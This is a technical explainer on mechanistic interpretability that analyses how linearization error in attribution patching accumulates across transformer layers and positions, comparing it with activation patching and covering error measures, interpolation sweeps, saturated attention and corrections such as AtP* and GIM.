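# How Linearization Error Accumulates Across Layers and Token Positions in Transformers

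## What a linear approximation of a transformer keeps and drops

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this computation in terms of its parts, and they often begin by finding which parts a given behaviour depends on. They can test a part directly by changing it, rerunning the network and looking at the output. A large model has too many parts to test each one this way, so researchers often estimate the effects by assuming that the output responds to each change along a straight line, whose slope they get from a gradient. Linearization error is the true response minus this estimate. It can arise at any nonlinear step between the changed part and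 the output, and a transformer has such steps in every layer and at every token position.

### The computation over layers and positions

The network first converts each token into a vector. Each position then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which at any depth is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer consists of an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each block multiplies the stream by one matrix to get its input, and multiplies its result by another before adding it back to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into logits.

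Only attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads working in parallel, and each head adds the following vector to the stream at position i:

hᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and where in the stream it puts the copy, and the attention weight Aᵢⱼ sets how much position i takes from position j. The attention weights also depend on the stream, because the head computes a query vector from xᵢ and a key vector from each xⱼ. It takes the dot products of the query with the keys as scores, then applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results.

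The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as GELU to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Normalization also handles each position separately. LayerNorm divides the vector by its standard deviation, and RMSNorm divides it by its root mean square. This divisor is called the normalization scale.

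The matrix multiplications and additions are linear. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* lists five sources of nonlinearity: the attention softmax, the neurons' activation function, the division by the normalization scale, the softmax that turns logits into probabilities, and the multiplication of values by attention weights. The multiplication is easy to overlook because a head's output is linear in either the values or the attention weights when the other is fixed. When both change, the change in output includes the change in the weights times the change in the values, a term that first-order estimates omit.

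### Activation patching and attribution patching

Suppose a researcher wants to know how GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In a contrasting prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The metric M is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Since the prompts are otherwise identical, most of the network's computation (recognising English, predicting a name) is the same in both runs and largely cancels when the runs are compared.

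Write a for one component's activation on the base prompt and a + δ for its activation on the contrasting prompt. The component can be as small as a single neuron or as large as the whole residual stream at one layer and position. Activation patching sets the component to a + δ, recomputes everything that depends on it, and records the true effect:

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching skips the rerun and multiplies the patch by the slope at the base point:

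Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) contains one slope for each number in the activation, which is how fast M changes when only that number changes slightly. The dot product multiplies each slope by how much the patch changes that number, then adds up the results.

Attribution patching needs far less computation than activation patching, which takes a separate forward pass for each component on every prompt. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes, to collect the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass, which yields the gradients for all components at once. Nanda compares the two methods on the attention heads of GPT-2 XL, using a 100-token prompt. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position takes 120,000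 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, making it 30,000 times faster. Nanda admits that this comparison is a little unfair to activation patching, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch separate positions only for the heads that matter.

Authors disagree about the base point. Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt and patches clean activations in, while Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean prompt and patch corrupted activations in. The choice affects the estimates because a curve generally has different slopes at its two ends, and because the rest of the network is in a different state on each prompt.

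A linear approximation keeps additivity within a layer. The estimate for an attention layer is exactly the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head is the sum over its positions. Estimates don't add up this way across layers, because a head in layer 8 already responds to what a head in layer 7 does. The approximation drops any effect that needs two changes together. Nanda's example is a head that works much like a logical AND, attending to a name only when its query carries information about which name is a repeat and its key carries the name's location. Activation patching also misses such an effect if it patches the two changes separately. But a patch to a large component, such as a whole residual stream, can carry both changes at once, in which case activation patching captures the joint effect and the linear estimate still misses it.

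### What the first-order estimate leaves out

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the linearization error with a Taylor expansion:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the patched activation. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope along one of the activation's values changes as one of those values changes. The product δᵀHδ is a single number, the curvature of M in the direction of the patch. If it is positive, the metric ends up higher than the initial slope implies and the estimate is too low; if it is negative, the estimate is too high. The factor of one half appears because the slope changes gradually over the course of the patch. H depends on the entire path from the component to the output, so every softmax, activation function and normalization along the way can contribute to it.

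The remainder Φ(δ) accounts for changes in curvature between the two endpoints. Zhang and Wang bound it by L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ is an upper limit on how fast H changes along the straight line from a to a + δ. When they estimated L₃ by probing H at three points on that line, the bound held for 82% of component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The bound always holds with the true L₃, so it presumably failed for the other pairs because three probes were too few to detect the fastest change.

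The Swish activation function, used in several open models, illustrates the size of the terms a linear approximation drops. It is defined as f(x) = x · sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. At x = 1, its slope is 0.928. Increasing the input by 0.2 increases the output by 0.1912, and the linear approximation captures 0.1855 of that. It drops the other 0.0056, which consists of a quadratic term of 0.0060 and higher-order terms totaling about −0.0004. If the input increases by only 0.1, the quadratic term is a quarter as large and the higher-order terms total about an eighth as much.

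However, researchers cannot make a patch arbitrarily small, because the two prompts fix δ. The expansion is most useful when the patch is short compared with the distance over which the curvature changes. For a longer patch, the remainder can be larger than the quadratic term. Some corrections add the quadratic term using a Hessian-vector product, and others average the gradient along the path.

### The derivative and the frozen linearization

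A second way to make a transformer linear, easily confused with the first, is to hold its attention weights fixed. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, recording the attention weights on the first run and holding them at those values on the second. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring normalization, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) extends the method to complete open-weight models by also freezing the normalization scale and the nonlinear factor of each activation function. This gives one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and summing the results reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives) does not reproduce the output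 when multiplied by the same embeddings. A first-order approximation is still exact at the base point, because it starts from the known output and uses the Jacobian only for the change. Despite the title, Golden states that the frozen map holds only at the input where it was computed and fails at nearby inputs.

Freezing Swish, x · sigmoid(x), at x = 1 gives a different line from differentiating it there. Freezing holds the sigmoid at 0.731, which gives a line from the origin through the curve at x = 1, with slope 0.731. Differentiating gives the tangent at that same point, with slope 0.928.

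| Change in input | True change in output | Error of the derivative | Error of the frozen map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0942 | 0.0015 | 0.0211 |
| 0.2 | 0.1912 | 0.0056 | 0.0450 |
| 0.4 | 0.3920 | 0.0209 | 0.0996 |

Each doubling of the change roughly quadruples the derivative's error and roughly doubles the frozen map's.

The same thing happens in a transformer wherever a frozen quantity depends on the input. The derivative of an attention head is the change in the values at the old attention weights plus the change in the attention weights at the old values. Freezing the attention weights drops the second term. The mismatch is even clearer with normalization. If the whole residual stream is scaled up by 1%, the output of RMSNorm stays practically the same. The derivative correctly gives practically no change, while the frozen map gives a 1% increase.

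Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, put an error bound on a frozen map of the whole network. They write each step of the transformer as a matrix that depends on the input X, and multiply the matrices into one operator, T_X, which connects every position and channel of the input to every position and channel of the output. It equals the Jacobian of a network whose attention weights, activation ratios and LayerNorm variances stay at their values on X. If F is the real network and ε a perturbation of the input, then:

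‖T_X(X + ε) − F(X + ε)‖ ≤ ‖T_X‖ ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖

The bound follows from the triangle inequality. If we ignore biases, T_X reproduces F(X) exactly at X, so the error on the left is the difference between T_Xε and the change in the network's output, F(X + ε) − F(X). The size of this difference is at most the sum of the sizes of those two terms. Both terms on the right shrink in proportion to ε, the second because a smooth network's output changes roughly in proportion to a small enough change in its input.

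If J is the true Jacobian at X, the error of the frozen map T_X under a perturbation ε is (T_X − J)ε plus terms of order ‖ε‖². When T_Xε and Jε differ, the error is therefore roughly proportional to ‖ε‖ for small ε. A slowly shrinking upper bound would not prove this, since the error itself could shrink faster. Replacing T_X with J removes the first term and leaves an error of order ‖ε‖².

The bound is also too loose to show that T_X predicts the output better than assuming no change. That assumption gives an error of exactly ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖, which is never more than the right-hand side. Atad and colleagues also give an upper bound for ‖T_X‖, a product over layers in which each attention block contributes a factor that grows with the square root of the number of tokens. This product can become extremely large in a deep network, but it is a worst case, and the error on ordinary text may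 be far smaller.

For large changes, the frozen line can be more accurate than the tangent. If the input to Swish moves from 3 to 0, the frozen line gives the correct output, 0, while the tangent gives −0.41. Atad and colleagues found a consistent result in a real model, Pythia-1B. They averaged T_X over three examples of a relation, such as the one between a teacher and a school, and applied the average to new subjects. On most relations, it matched the model's own answer more often than an older method based on the ordinary Jacobian, even though that method scales its Jacobian up by a factor of 2.5. However, they compared the methods at the input embeddings, and the older method was designed for intermediate layers, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from freezing.

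Plain attribution patching uses the derivative, but Nanda suggests treating the normalization scales as constants in the backward pass. This gives a hybrid that freezes the scales and differentiates the rest.

### Why the scores matter

Researchers use these scores to decide which components cause a behaviour. They rank the components and study the top ones as the circuit for the task, so an error in the scores can change the explanation. Zhang and Wang report that in GPT-2 on the IOI task, head 11 in layer 4 ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A circuit made of the top 20 heads by attribution patching would therefore omit it.

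An underestimate of this kind is usually worse than an overestimate. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter and then run activation patching on the highest-ranked components. This exposes components that scored too high, but one that scored too low may never be tested. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also caution that low error in the scores does not imply a faithful circuit. Even a perfect score describes a patch to a single component with the others left alone, while a test of the circuit intervenes on many components together.

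## Measuring linearization error against activation patching

Researchers measure linearization error by computing the true effect Δ and the first-order estimate Δ̂ for the same patches, then subtracting. The size of the error depends on which prompts, base point, components and metric they choose, and most of these choices also affect Δ itself, so error figures from different papers are rarely comparable.

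### Setting up the comparison

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that every activation has a counterpart at the same position. They usually differ in one detail, which keeps most patches small. For example, Kramár and colleagues had models name the country Barcelona is in on one prompt and the country Beijing is in on the other, and chose places that are each a single token. They also tested how much this close match helps by pairing two unrelated sentences, and found that attribution patching was only somewhat less effective at finding the important components for that pair.

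Both scores must use the same base point. With the clean prompt as the base, Δ measures how much the model's answer depends on the component. With the corrupted prompt as the base, it measures how far the component can restore the right answer on its own. Nanda points out that if either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one on the corrupted prompt brings the answer back, but corrupting one on the clean prompt has no effect. A comparison that took Δ from one direction and Δ̂ from the other would count this difference as linearization error.

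Patching larger components usually produces larger linearization errors. In GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, Nanda found that attribution patching approximated activation patching poorly for whole residual streams and the first MLP layer, but well for other layer outputs and for attention heads and their parts. The error also depends on where in a component the patch is applied. Replacing a neuron's value just before or just after its activation function has the same true effect, but Kramár and colleagues patch it after, because the path to the output then contains one fewer nonlinearity.

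The metric can add its own linearization error, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the pitfalls of metrics at length. Suppose the model is choosing between two answers, and a patch reduces the correct answer's logit advantage linearly from 5 to 0. Attribution patching estimates the change in logit difference exactly. The probability of the correct answer falls from 0.993 to 0.5, a change of −0.493, but the slope at the base point gives an estimate of −0.033. The log probability changes by −0.686, and its estimate is also −0.033. The final softmax causes all of the error in these two estimates, since everything before it was linear.

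Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because probability exaggerates effects near a threshold, while log probability can saturate and cannot control for a patch that raises the logits of both answers. Kramár and colleagues use negative log probability instead, noting that the logit difference might favour attribution patching and that it depends on the researcher's choice of wrong answer, which may be arbitrary when several completions are plausible.

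After making these choices, the researcher computes Δ̂ for every component, and Δ for every component or, in a large model, for a sample. The sample should include components with low attribution scores, because some may be important ones that attribution patching missed.

With several prompt pairs, it is safer to compute the error on each pair before averaging. If a component raises M by 0.5 on one pair and lowers it by 0.5 on another, its average effect is 0, but the average size of its effect is 0.5. Kramár and colleagues define the true contribution as the size of the average effect, but they estimate it by averaging the sizes, so that opposite signs are less likely to cause a component to be missed. For this component, the true contribution would be 0 and the estimate would be 0.5, even if the estimate for each pair were exact.

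### Error measures

The following five heads are invented to show how the common error measures behave.

| Head | True effect Δ | Estimate Δ̂ | Error Δ − Δ̂ | Size of error relative to true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 10% |
| B | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 88% |
| C | 0.300 | 0.500 | −0.200 | 67% |
| D | −0.200 | −0.250 | 0.050 | 25% |
| E | 0.001 | 0.011 | −0.010 | 1,000% |

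Head E has the smallest error but by far the largest relative error, because its true effect is almost zero. Including it raises the mean relative error from 47% to 238%. If its true effect were exactly zero, its relative error would be undefined. One solution is to divide the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute true effects, as Zhang and colleagues do. This gives 46% here, and E hardly affects it. For a single component with almost no effect, the absolute error is more informative than the relative error.

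R², the squared correlation between the two sets of scores, is 0.58 in this example. It would stay the same if every estimate were multiplied by ten, so researchers often report it with the slope of a fitted line. But the slope depends on which score is on which axis. The least-squares slope is 0.86 with the true effect on the vertical axis and 0.67 with the estimate there. The product of the two slopes is R², so both can be below 1 when the points are scattered, and we can't tell from either one alone whether the estimates are generally too large.

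Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, and it treats a swap between two negligible components like a swap at the top. If we rank the heads by the size of their effect, Spearman's coefficient is 0.7, mainly because B drops from second place to fourth. Zhang and Wang report Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Its values ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion. Ignoring ties, 0.72 means that 86% of pairs were in the right order. On that same task, however, the estimates for the five most important components were off by an average of 52% of the range of true effects.

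That second figure is the top-5 relative error, Zhang and Wang's main measure. They take the mean absolute error over the five components with the largest true effects and divide it by the range of all the true effects. Using the range avoids dividing by nearly zero, but one extreme component can widen it and make every error look small. The measure also ignores components outside the top five, even when attribution patching wrongly scores them highly. In the table, the top-2 version is 33%, which excludes the overestimate for C.

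Across five models for each task, Zhang and Wang found top-5 errors of 15–22% on IOI and 42–69% on factual completion. They corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping names and the factual completion prompts by replacing the token at one position with a random one, so the gap might come from the patches as much as the task. But random tokens do not always produce large errors. The same corruption gave errors of 7–44% on Greater-Than, where the model completes a year that must be later than one in the prompt.

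Mean absolute error is the average size of Δ − Δ̂ over all components, which is 0.212 in the table. It doesn't show how unevenly the errors are distributed, and here B accounts for two thirds of the total. It also depends on how many irrelevant components we include. Adding 95 heads with no effect and an estimate of zero would lower it to 0.011 without improving any estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that errors were similarly concentrated in GPT-2, where four components accounted for 80% of the total. They also found that many errors on a single prompt share a sign, so the signed average is also worth reporting.

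The false-negative rate is the share of the K truly most important components that are missing from the top K ranked by estimate. In the table, it is 50% for the top two heads, because C takes the place of B, but zero for the top four, so it depends heavily on the cutoff. It also counts every miss equally, regardless of how important the missed component is. In GPT-2 on IOI, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching recovered 95% of the top 20 heads but missed the seventh most important one. Kramár and colleagues avoid a single cutoff by counting the forward passes needed to find the K most important components for many values of K. In the table, checking heads in order of estimated size takes four checks to find the top two.

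### A weak fit with good circuit recovery

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to edges, the connections that carry one component's output into a later component. They compared the scores with those from activation patching on a task where a small model completes Python docstrings. The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531. The model has four layers and no MLPs, so neuron activation functions cannot be the cause of the weak fit.

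Syed and colleagues take the slope to suggest that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope does not establish a general doubling. Their reading requires the attribution scores to be on the horizontal axis, which fits their description of the worst overestimate as the rightmost point. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, swapping the axes would give a slope of 0.27/0.531, or about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would suggest that attribution patching halves the effects. The two sets of scores have almost the same spread, with standard deviations that differ by about 2%. When one edge had an attribution score 1 unit higher than another, its true effect was on average only 0.53 units higher. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring edges should therefore expect many of their true effects to be smaller than their scores.

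Even so, the attribution scores were good at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues tested them on IOI, Greater-Than and the docstring task, for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand. They kept the edges with the largest scores and, at various cutoffs, compared the share of circuit edges they recovered with the share of other edges they wrongly included. On two of the three tasks, this ranking did better than ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which uses activation patching to remove unimportant edges. On the remaining task, ACDC did better when its metric was KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

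A poor estimate of an edge's effect can still put the edge on the correct side of a cutoff. An edge with a true effect of 0.5 and a score of 1 stays in the circuit at any cutoff below 0.5, just as it would with an accurate score. On IOI, circuit edges generally had scores further from zero, and only six edges outside the circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. Large errors lower R² even when they don't change which edges are selected, so a few outliers can reduce it considerably. The reported R² also came from the docstring task alone, and the fit may have been better on the others.

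R² measures agreement with activation patching, while the recovery test measures agreement with circuits that people found, and these can conflict. Nanda gives the example of backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. Their nonlinear responses can cancel over the whole patch, so activation patching shows little effect, but the slope at the base point can still be large. Attribution patching then flags a head that a human researcher might well include. Syed and colleagues caution that the human circuits are imperfect. Beating ACDC also doesn't mean beating exact measurements in general, because ACDC is a particular search procedure with its own errors. Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept improved recovery on the docstring task, so the exact measurements still added information.

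Attribution patching can approximate activation patching well in one model but poorly in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They corrupted the instructions in the same ways for both models, patched the residual stream of the component that generates actions, and measured the effect on that component's prediction error. Attribution patching tracked activation patching closely in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. The models differ in several ways, including how the action generator reads the instruction, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

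### The interpolation sweep

An interpolation sweep applies the patch gradually, which gives more information about why an estimate failed than an error score does. The researcher sets the component to a + tδ for values of t from 0 to 1, reruns the rest of the network each time, and plots the metric m(t) = M(a + tδ). The curve starts at the base run and ends at the activation patching result. Attribution patching is a straight line from the same starting point with slope Δ̂, and its vertical distance from the curve at t = 1 is the linearization error.

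These simple curves, measured from their starting value, illustrate the main patterns.

| Change in metric at t | Estimate | True effect | Change halfway | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Linear response, no error |
| 2t − t² | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | Response flattens, estimate too high |
| t⁴ | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | Saturation at the base point, effect missed |
| t − 2t² | 1 | −1 | 0.00 | Response reverses, estimate has the wrong sign |
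| t − 2t² + 2t³ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | Curved response, errors cancel at the end |

The second derivative of the curve at t = 0 is the curvature δᵀHδ. For 2t − t² it is −2, and half of that equals the error of −1. For t⁴ it is zero even though the estimate misses the whole effect, so the error can be large despite zero curvature at the base point if the curve bends further along. Checking only the endpoint can also be misleading. The last curve has zero error there by coincidence, but a patch half as large would have a true effect of 0.25 and an estimate of 0.5.

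Syed and colleagues ran this sweep on the edge with the worst overestimate. Corrupting the edge slightly increased the logit difference, a surprising result because a higher difference means better performance. The curve was concave, rising quickly at first and then bending downward, so its initial slope overestimated the increase. Two other outliers, also edges directly from the model's embeddings, had concave curves too. Syed and colleagues suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input because it corresponds to no real token. If so, the errors on these edges may be larger than those on edges deeper in the network.

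The sweep can also reveal mistakes in the code. Near t = 0, the curve's slope should match Δ̂. If it doesn't, the two methods may be using different base points, or the backward pass may hold constant something that the forward pass recomputes, such as the normalization scale. Eleven evenly spaced points take nine more forward passes than the two endpoints alone, so the sweep is practical for the worst outliers but not for every component. A sharp bend between two points may need a finer grid.

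### Metrics with zero gradient

Attribution patching fails if the metric has zero gradient at the base point, because every component then gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues describe this problem for the KL divergence between the patched model's output probabilities and those of the unpatched run. This divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal, so if the unpatched run is also the base point, the gradient with respect to every activation is zero.

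Suppose the unpatched model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and a patch moves the logit difference from 0 to 1. The probabilities become 0.731 and 0.269, and the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.120. The linear estimate of the KL divergence is 0, so the linearization error is the entire effect. On a sweep, the curve starts flat and then bends upward, which looks much like saturation. Here the flatness comes from the metric, and the logit difference could still be changing linearly.

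ACDC can use KL divergence because it reruns the model with each patch and doesn't need a gradient. Attribution patching does need one, and KL divergence from the unpatched output has zero gradient at the unpatched run, as does any other smooth distance from that output, such as squared error. Accuracy stays constant until the top answer changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For attribution patching, Syed and colleagues switched to task-specific metrics such as the logit difference. Taking the gradient on the other prompt would also usually work, since the output there differs from the reference distribution, but this changes the base point and therefore Δ.

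### Limits of activation patching as a reference

Activation patching gives the exact effect of a particular intervention, up to rounding, but a researcher may want to know a different effect. It usually patches one component at a time, so a component can appear unimportant because another compensates for it. Patching components jointly can expose this. Kramár and colleagues note that the measured effect can therefore differ sharply from the component's direct effect on the output, which excludes the responses of later components. Even when attribution patching matches activation patching perfectly, it can give a low score to a component that contributes heavily to the unpatched model's output.

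Patching can also put the network in a state that no prompt would produce, because the patched activation and the activations around it come from different prompts and may never occur together. In a sweep between two real activations, the intermediate activations are themselves artificial. A large response could therefore reflect how the network handles an unfamiliar combination rather than how it normally performs the task.

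Rounding matters when the effects are small, because Δ is then the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that their correction reduced the mean absolute error in Gemma-2-9B by 17–26%, measured against 32-bit activation patching. When they recalculated the outputs in 64-bit precision, the reduction was 10–23%, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from rounding in the reference.

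Finally, the true effect is specific to a pair of prompts. A component with the same activation on both prompts gets a score of zero, however much the model depends on it. Averaging over many pairs makes the result depend less on any one pair, but it can hide specialized components. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that had a real effect only on a single prompt, such as one containing a particular name, so their average effect was small.

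## Saturated attention and how to correct for it

An attention head can put nearly all its weight on one position. A small change in that position's attention score then hardly affects the weight, but a large change can move the weight to other positions. Attribution patching uses only the slope at the base point, so it can give the head's queries and keys attribution scores near zero even when patching them would redirect its attention.

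### How saturation hides a change

Suppose a patch changes a single key. For any one query, this changes a single attention score, s, and the weight on that position is

p = eˢ / (eˢ + Z) = sigmoid(s − log Z)

For a position with score s and attention weight p, Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores, which stay fixed. The score gap is s − log Z, which is the difference between the two scores when there is only one other position. The slope of p with respect to s is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

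If the gap is 8 on the base prompt, the attention weight is 0.9997. A patch that lowers the score by 10 reduces the gap to −2 and the weight to 0.119, a change of −0.880. The slope at the base point is only 0.000335, so the linear estimate of this change is −0.0034, about 260 times too small.

| Fall in score | New weight | True change in weight | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.998 | −0.002 | −0.0007 |
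| 5 | 0.953 | −0.047 | −0.0017 |
| 8 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −0.0027 |
| 10 | 0.119 | −0.880 | −0.0034 |

Most of the change happens where the gap is near zero, far from the base point. The second derivative at the base point is also nearly zero, so adding the quadratic term only brings the estimate to −0.020.

Using the other prompt as the base point works much better here. The gap then starts at −2, where the slope is 0.105, so the estimate is 1.05 for a true change of 0.880. But swapping the prompts doesn't help if the weight is close to 0 or 1 on both prompts. If the gap goes from 8 to −8, the weight changes by −0.999, but the linear estimate has a magnitude of only about 0.005 with either prompt as the base point.

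According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α). This is because a change in the score adds directly to the log odds of the weight, log(α/(1 − α)). For small α, the log odds start at about −log(1/α), so a rise of log(1/α) brings them to about zero and the weight to about one half. For example, a weight of 0.01 needs a rise of about 4.6 to reach one half. A rise of 2.6 brings it to only 0.12, and a rise of 6.6 brings it to 0.88.

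The same rule applies to a saturated weight if we take α to be the combined weight of the other positions. In the example, α is 0.0003, so the threshold log(1/α) is about 8. Lowering the saturated score by 10 has the same effect as raising all the other scores by 10, which is about 2 past the threshold, so the combined weight of the other positions rises to about 0.88.

The rule assumes that the query and the other scores stay fixed. When a researcher patches the residual stream at an earlier position, this assumption holds only in the first attention block that reads the patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz also treat the normalization before that block as linear, which is accurate only for patches that are small compared with the stream. In their experiments, the rule's first-order description fit the first block well. However, excluding IOI, attention to the patched position rose most in a later block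 at 34–64% of the places they examined, depending on the model.

### The query-key fix

Kramár and colleagues found errors of this kind in the open model Pythia-12B. They ranked the queries, keys, values and outputs of its attention heads at every position, using the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing. Attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Patching many of these caused a large change in at least one attention weight, as we would expect if saturation had hidden their effects.

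Their method, AtP\*, corrects the scores of queries and keys by computing the softmax exactly and linearizing only what comes after it. (AtP\* also includes GradDrop, which deals with effects that cancel across layers.) For a query at position i, the correction has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts. Save the keys and attention weights from the base prompt and the queries from the contrasting prompt.
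2. Run a backward pass on the base prompt to get gᵢⱼ = ∂M/∂Aᵢⱼ, the slope of the metric with respect to each attention weight.
3. Combine the query from the contrasting prompt with the base keys and apply the softmax, which gives the new weights A′ᵢⱼ.
4. Multiply each change in weight by its slope and add up the results:

Δ̂(query i) = Σⱼ (A′ᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) gᵢⱼ

A key at position j affects every query that can attend to it, so its estimate also sums over the queries:

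Δ̂(key j) = Σᵢ Σₖ (A′ᵢₖ − Aᵢₖ) gᵢₖ

Here A′ᵢₖ are the weights after replacing only key j. Computing them directly takes a softmax over up to T positions for each of T queries and each of T keys, so the cost grows with T³. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that only one score per query changes. The weights on the other positions keep their proportions, so the new weight on position j determines all the rest, and the formula becomes

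Δ̂(key j) = Σᵢ [(A′ᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) / (1 − Aᵢⱼ)] · (gᵢⱼ − Σₖ Aᵢₖ gᵢₖ)

The sum over k is the same for every key, so it needs computing only once per query, and the total computation grows with T². On a 1,024-token prompt, this reduces the computation by roughly a factor of a thousand. The fix is for attention weights close to 1, where dividing by 1 − Aᵢⱼ could cause numerical problems, so Kramár and colleagues do this part of the calculation with logarithms.

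In the running example, suppose the metric rises by 1 per unit of weight on the saturated position and does not depend on the other weights. Then gᵢⱼ is 1 and the sum over k is 0.9997. The second bracket is therefore 0.0003, which cancels the denominator and leaves the true change of −0.880.

Correcting all queries and keys adds less than two forward passes of compute to plain attribution patching. With the fix, attribution patching missed far fewer important components in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, and the fix accounted for most of the improvement from AtP\*. It also helped when Kramár and colleagues averaged over 120 IOI prompt pairs. For attention components averaged over many prompts, they recommend the fix without GradDrop, because the cancellations that GradDrop targets tend to differ between prompts.

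This evidence is about rankings; Kramár and colleagues did not report how closely the corrected estimates matched the size of the true effects. They tested only Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

The fix is exact up to the head's output, because that output is linear in the attention weights when the values stay the same. Later computation is still linearized, including the softmaxes of later layers. The fix also applies only to queries and keys themselves. If a neuron in layer 3 changes a query in layer 10, its score still depends on the slope of the softmax in layer 10, and saturation there can hide the neuron's effect. Each estimate replaces one query or one key, so it does not cover several keys changing at once.

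Zhang and Wang argue that local corrections like this are inherently incomplete, because most of the error comes from the network's response further downstream. They compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the metric over the rest of the network. The network's curvature was 2–66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with the neuron's. When they corrected the estimates using only the neuron's curvature, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

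This is good evidence that downstream error can be large, but it doesn't test the query-key fix. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works on different components. The fix recomputes the softmax instead of using its local curvature, which would help little in the running example. Recomputing removes the error from that step however strongly the softmax curves, but leaves the downstream error in place.

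### Redundant positions and GIM

A score can also have a small gradient because the head finds the same information at several positions. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. For a single query, with scores aⱼ, weights Aⱼ and slopes gⱼ, they write the gradient as

∂M/∂aⱼ = Aⱼ Σₖ Aₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

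The products of attention weights are tiny in a saturated head. A redundant head can have moderate weights, but the positions that receive them have nearly equal slopes, so raising one score takes weight from a position that was contributing nearly the same thing.

For example, suppose three positions have scores of 8, 8 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, and the metric is the head's output. Lowering the first score by 10 changes the output by only −0.0002, because nearly all of the first position's weight moves to the second. Lowering the first two scores by 10 each changes it by −0.787.

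Activation patching also finds almost no effect when it lowers either score alone, so the first-order estimate agrees with the true effect and there is no linearization error by the definition used here. Edin and colleagues consider both results misleading. They borrow an analogy from the causality researcher Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have been fatal. Stopping one soldier would not save the prisoner, but both are responsible. Edin and colleagues would not credit a backup that starts contributing only after something else has been removed.

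Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass. The one aimed at self-repair divides the attention scores by a temperature above 1 before computing the slope of the softmax. This flattens the weights, so positions with different contents get more influence on the gradient. With a temperature of 2, the scores 8, 8 and 0 become 4, 4 and 0. The third position's weight rises from 0.0002 to 0.009, and the slope for the first score rises from 0.00008 to 0.0045. (If the calculation includes the factor of 1/2 from dividing the scores by 2, the new slope is half that.)

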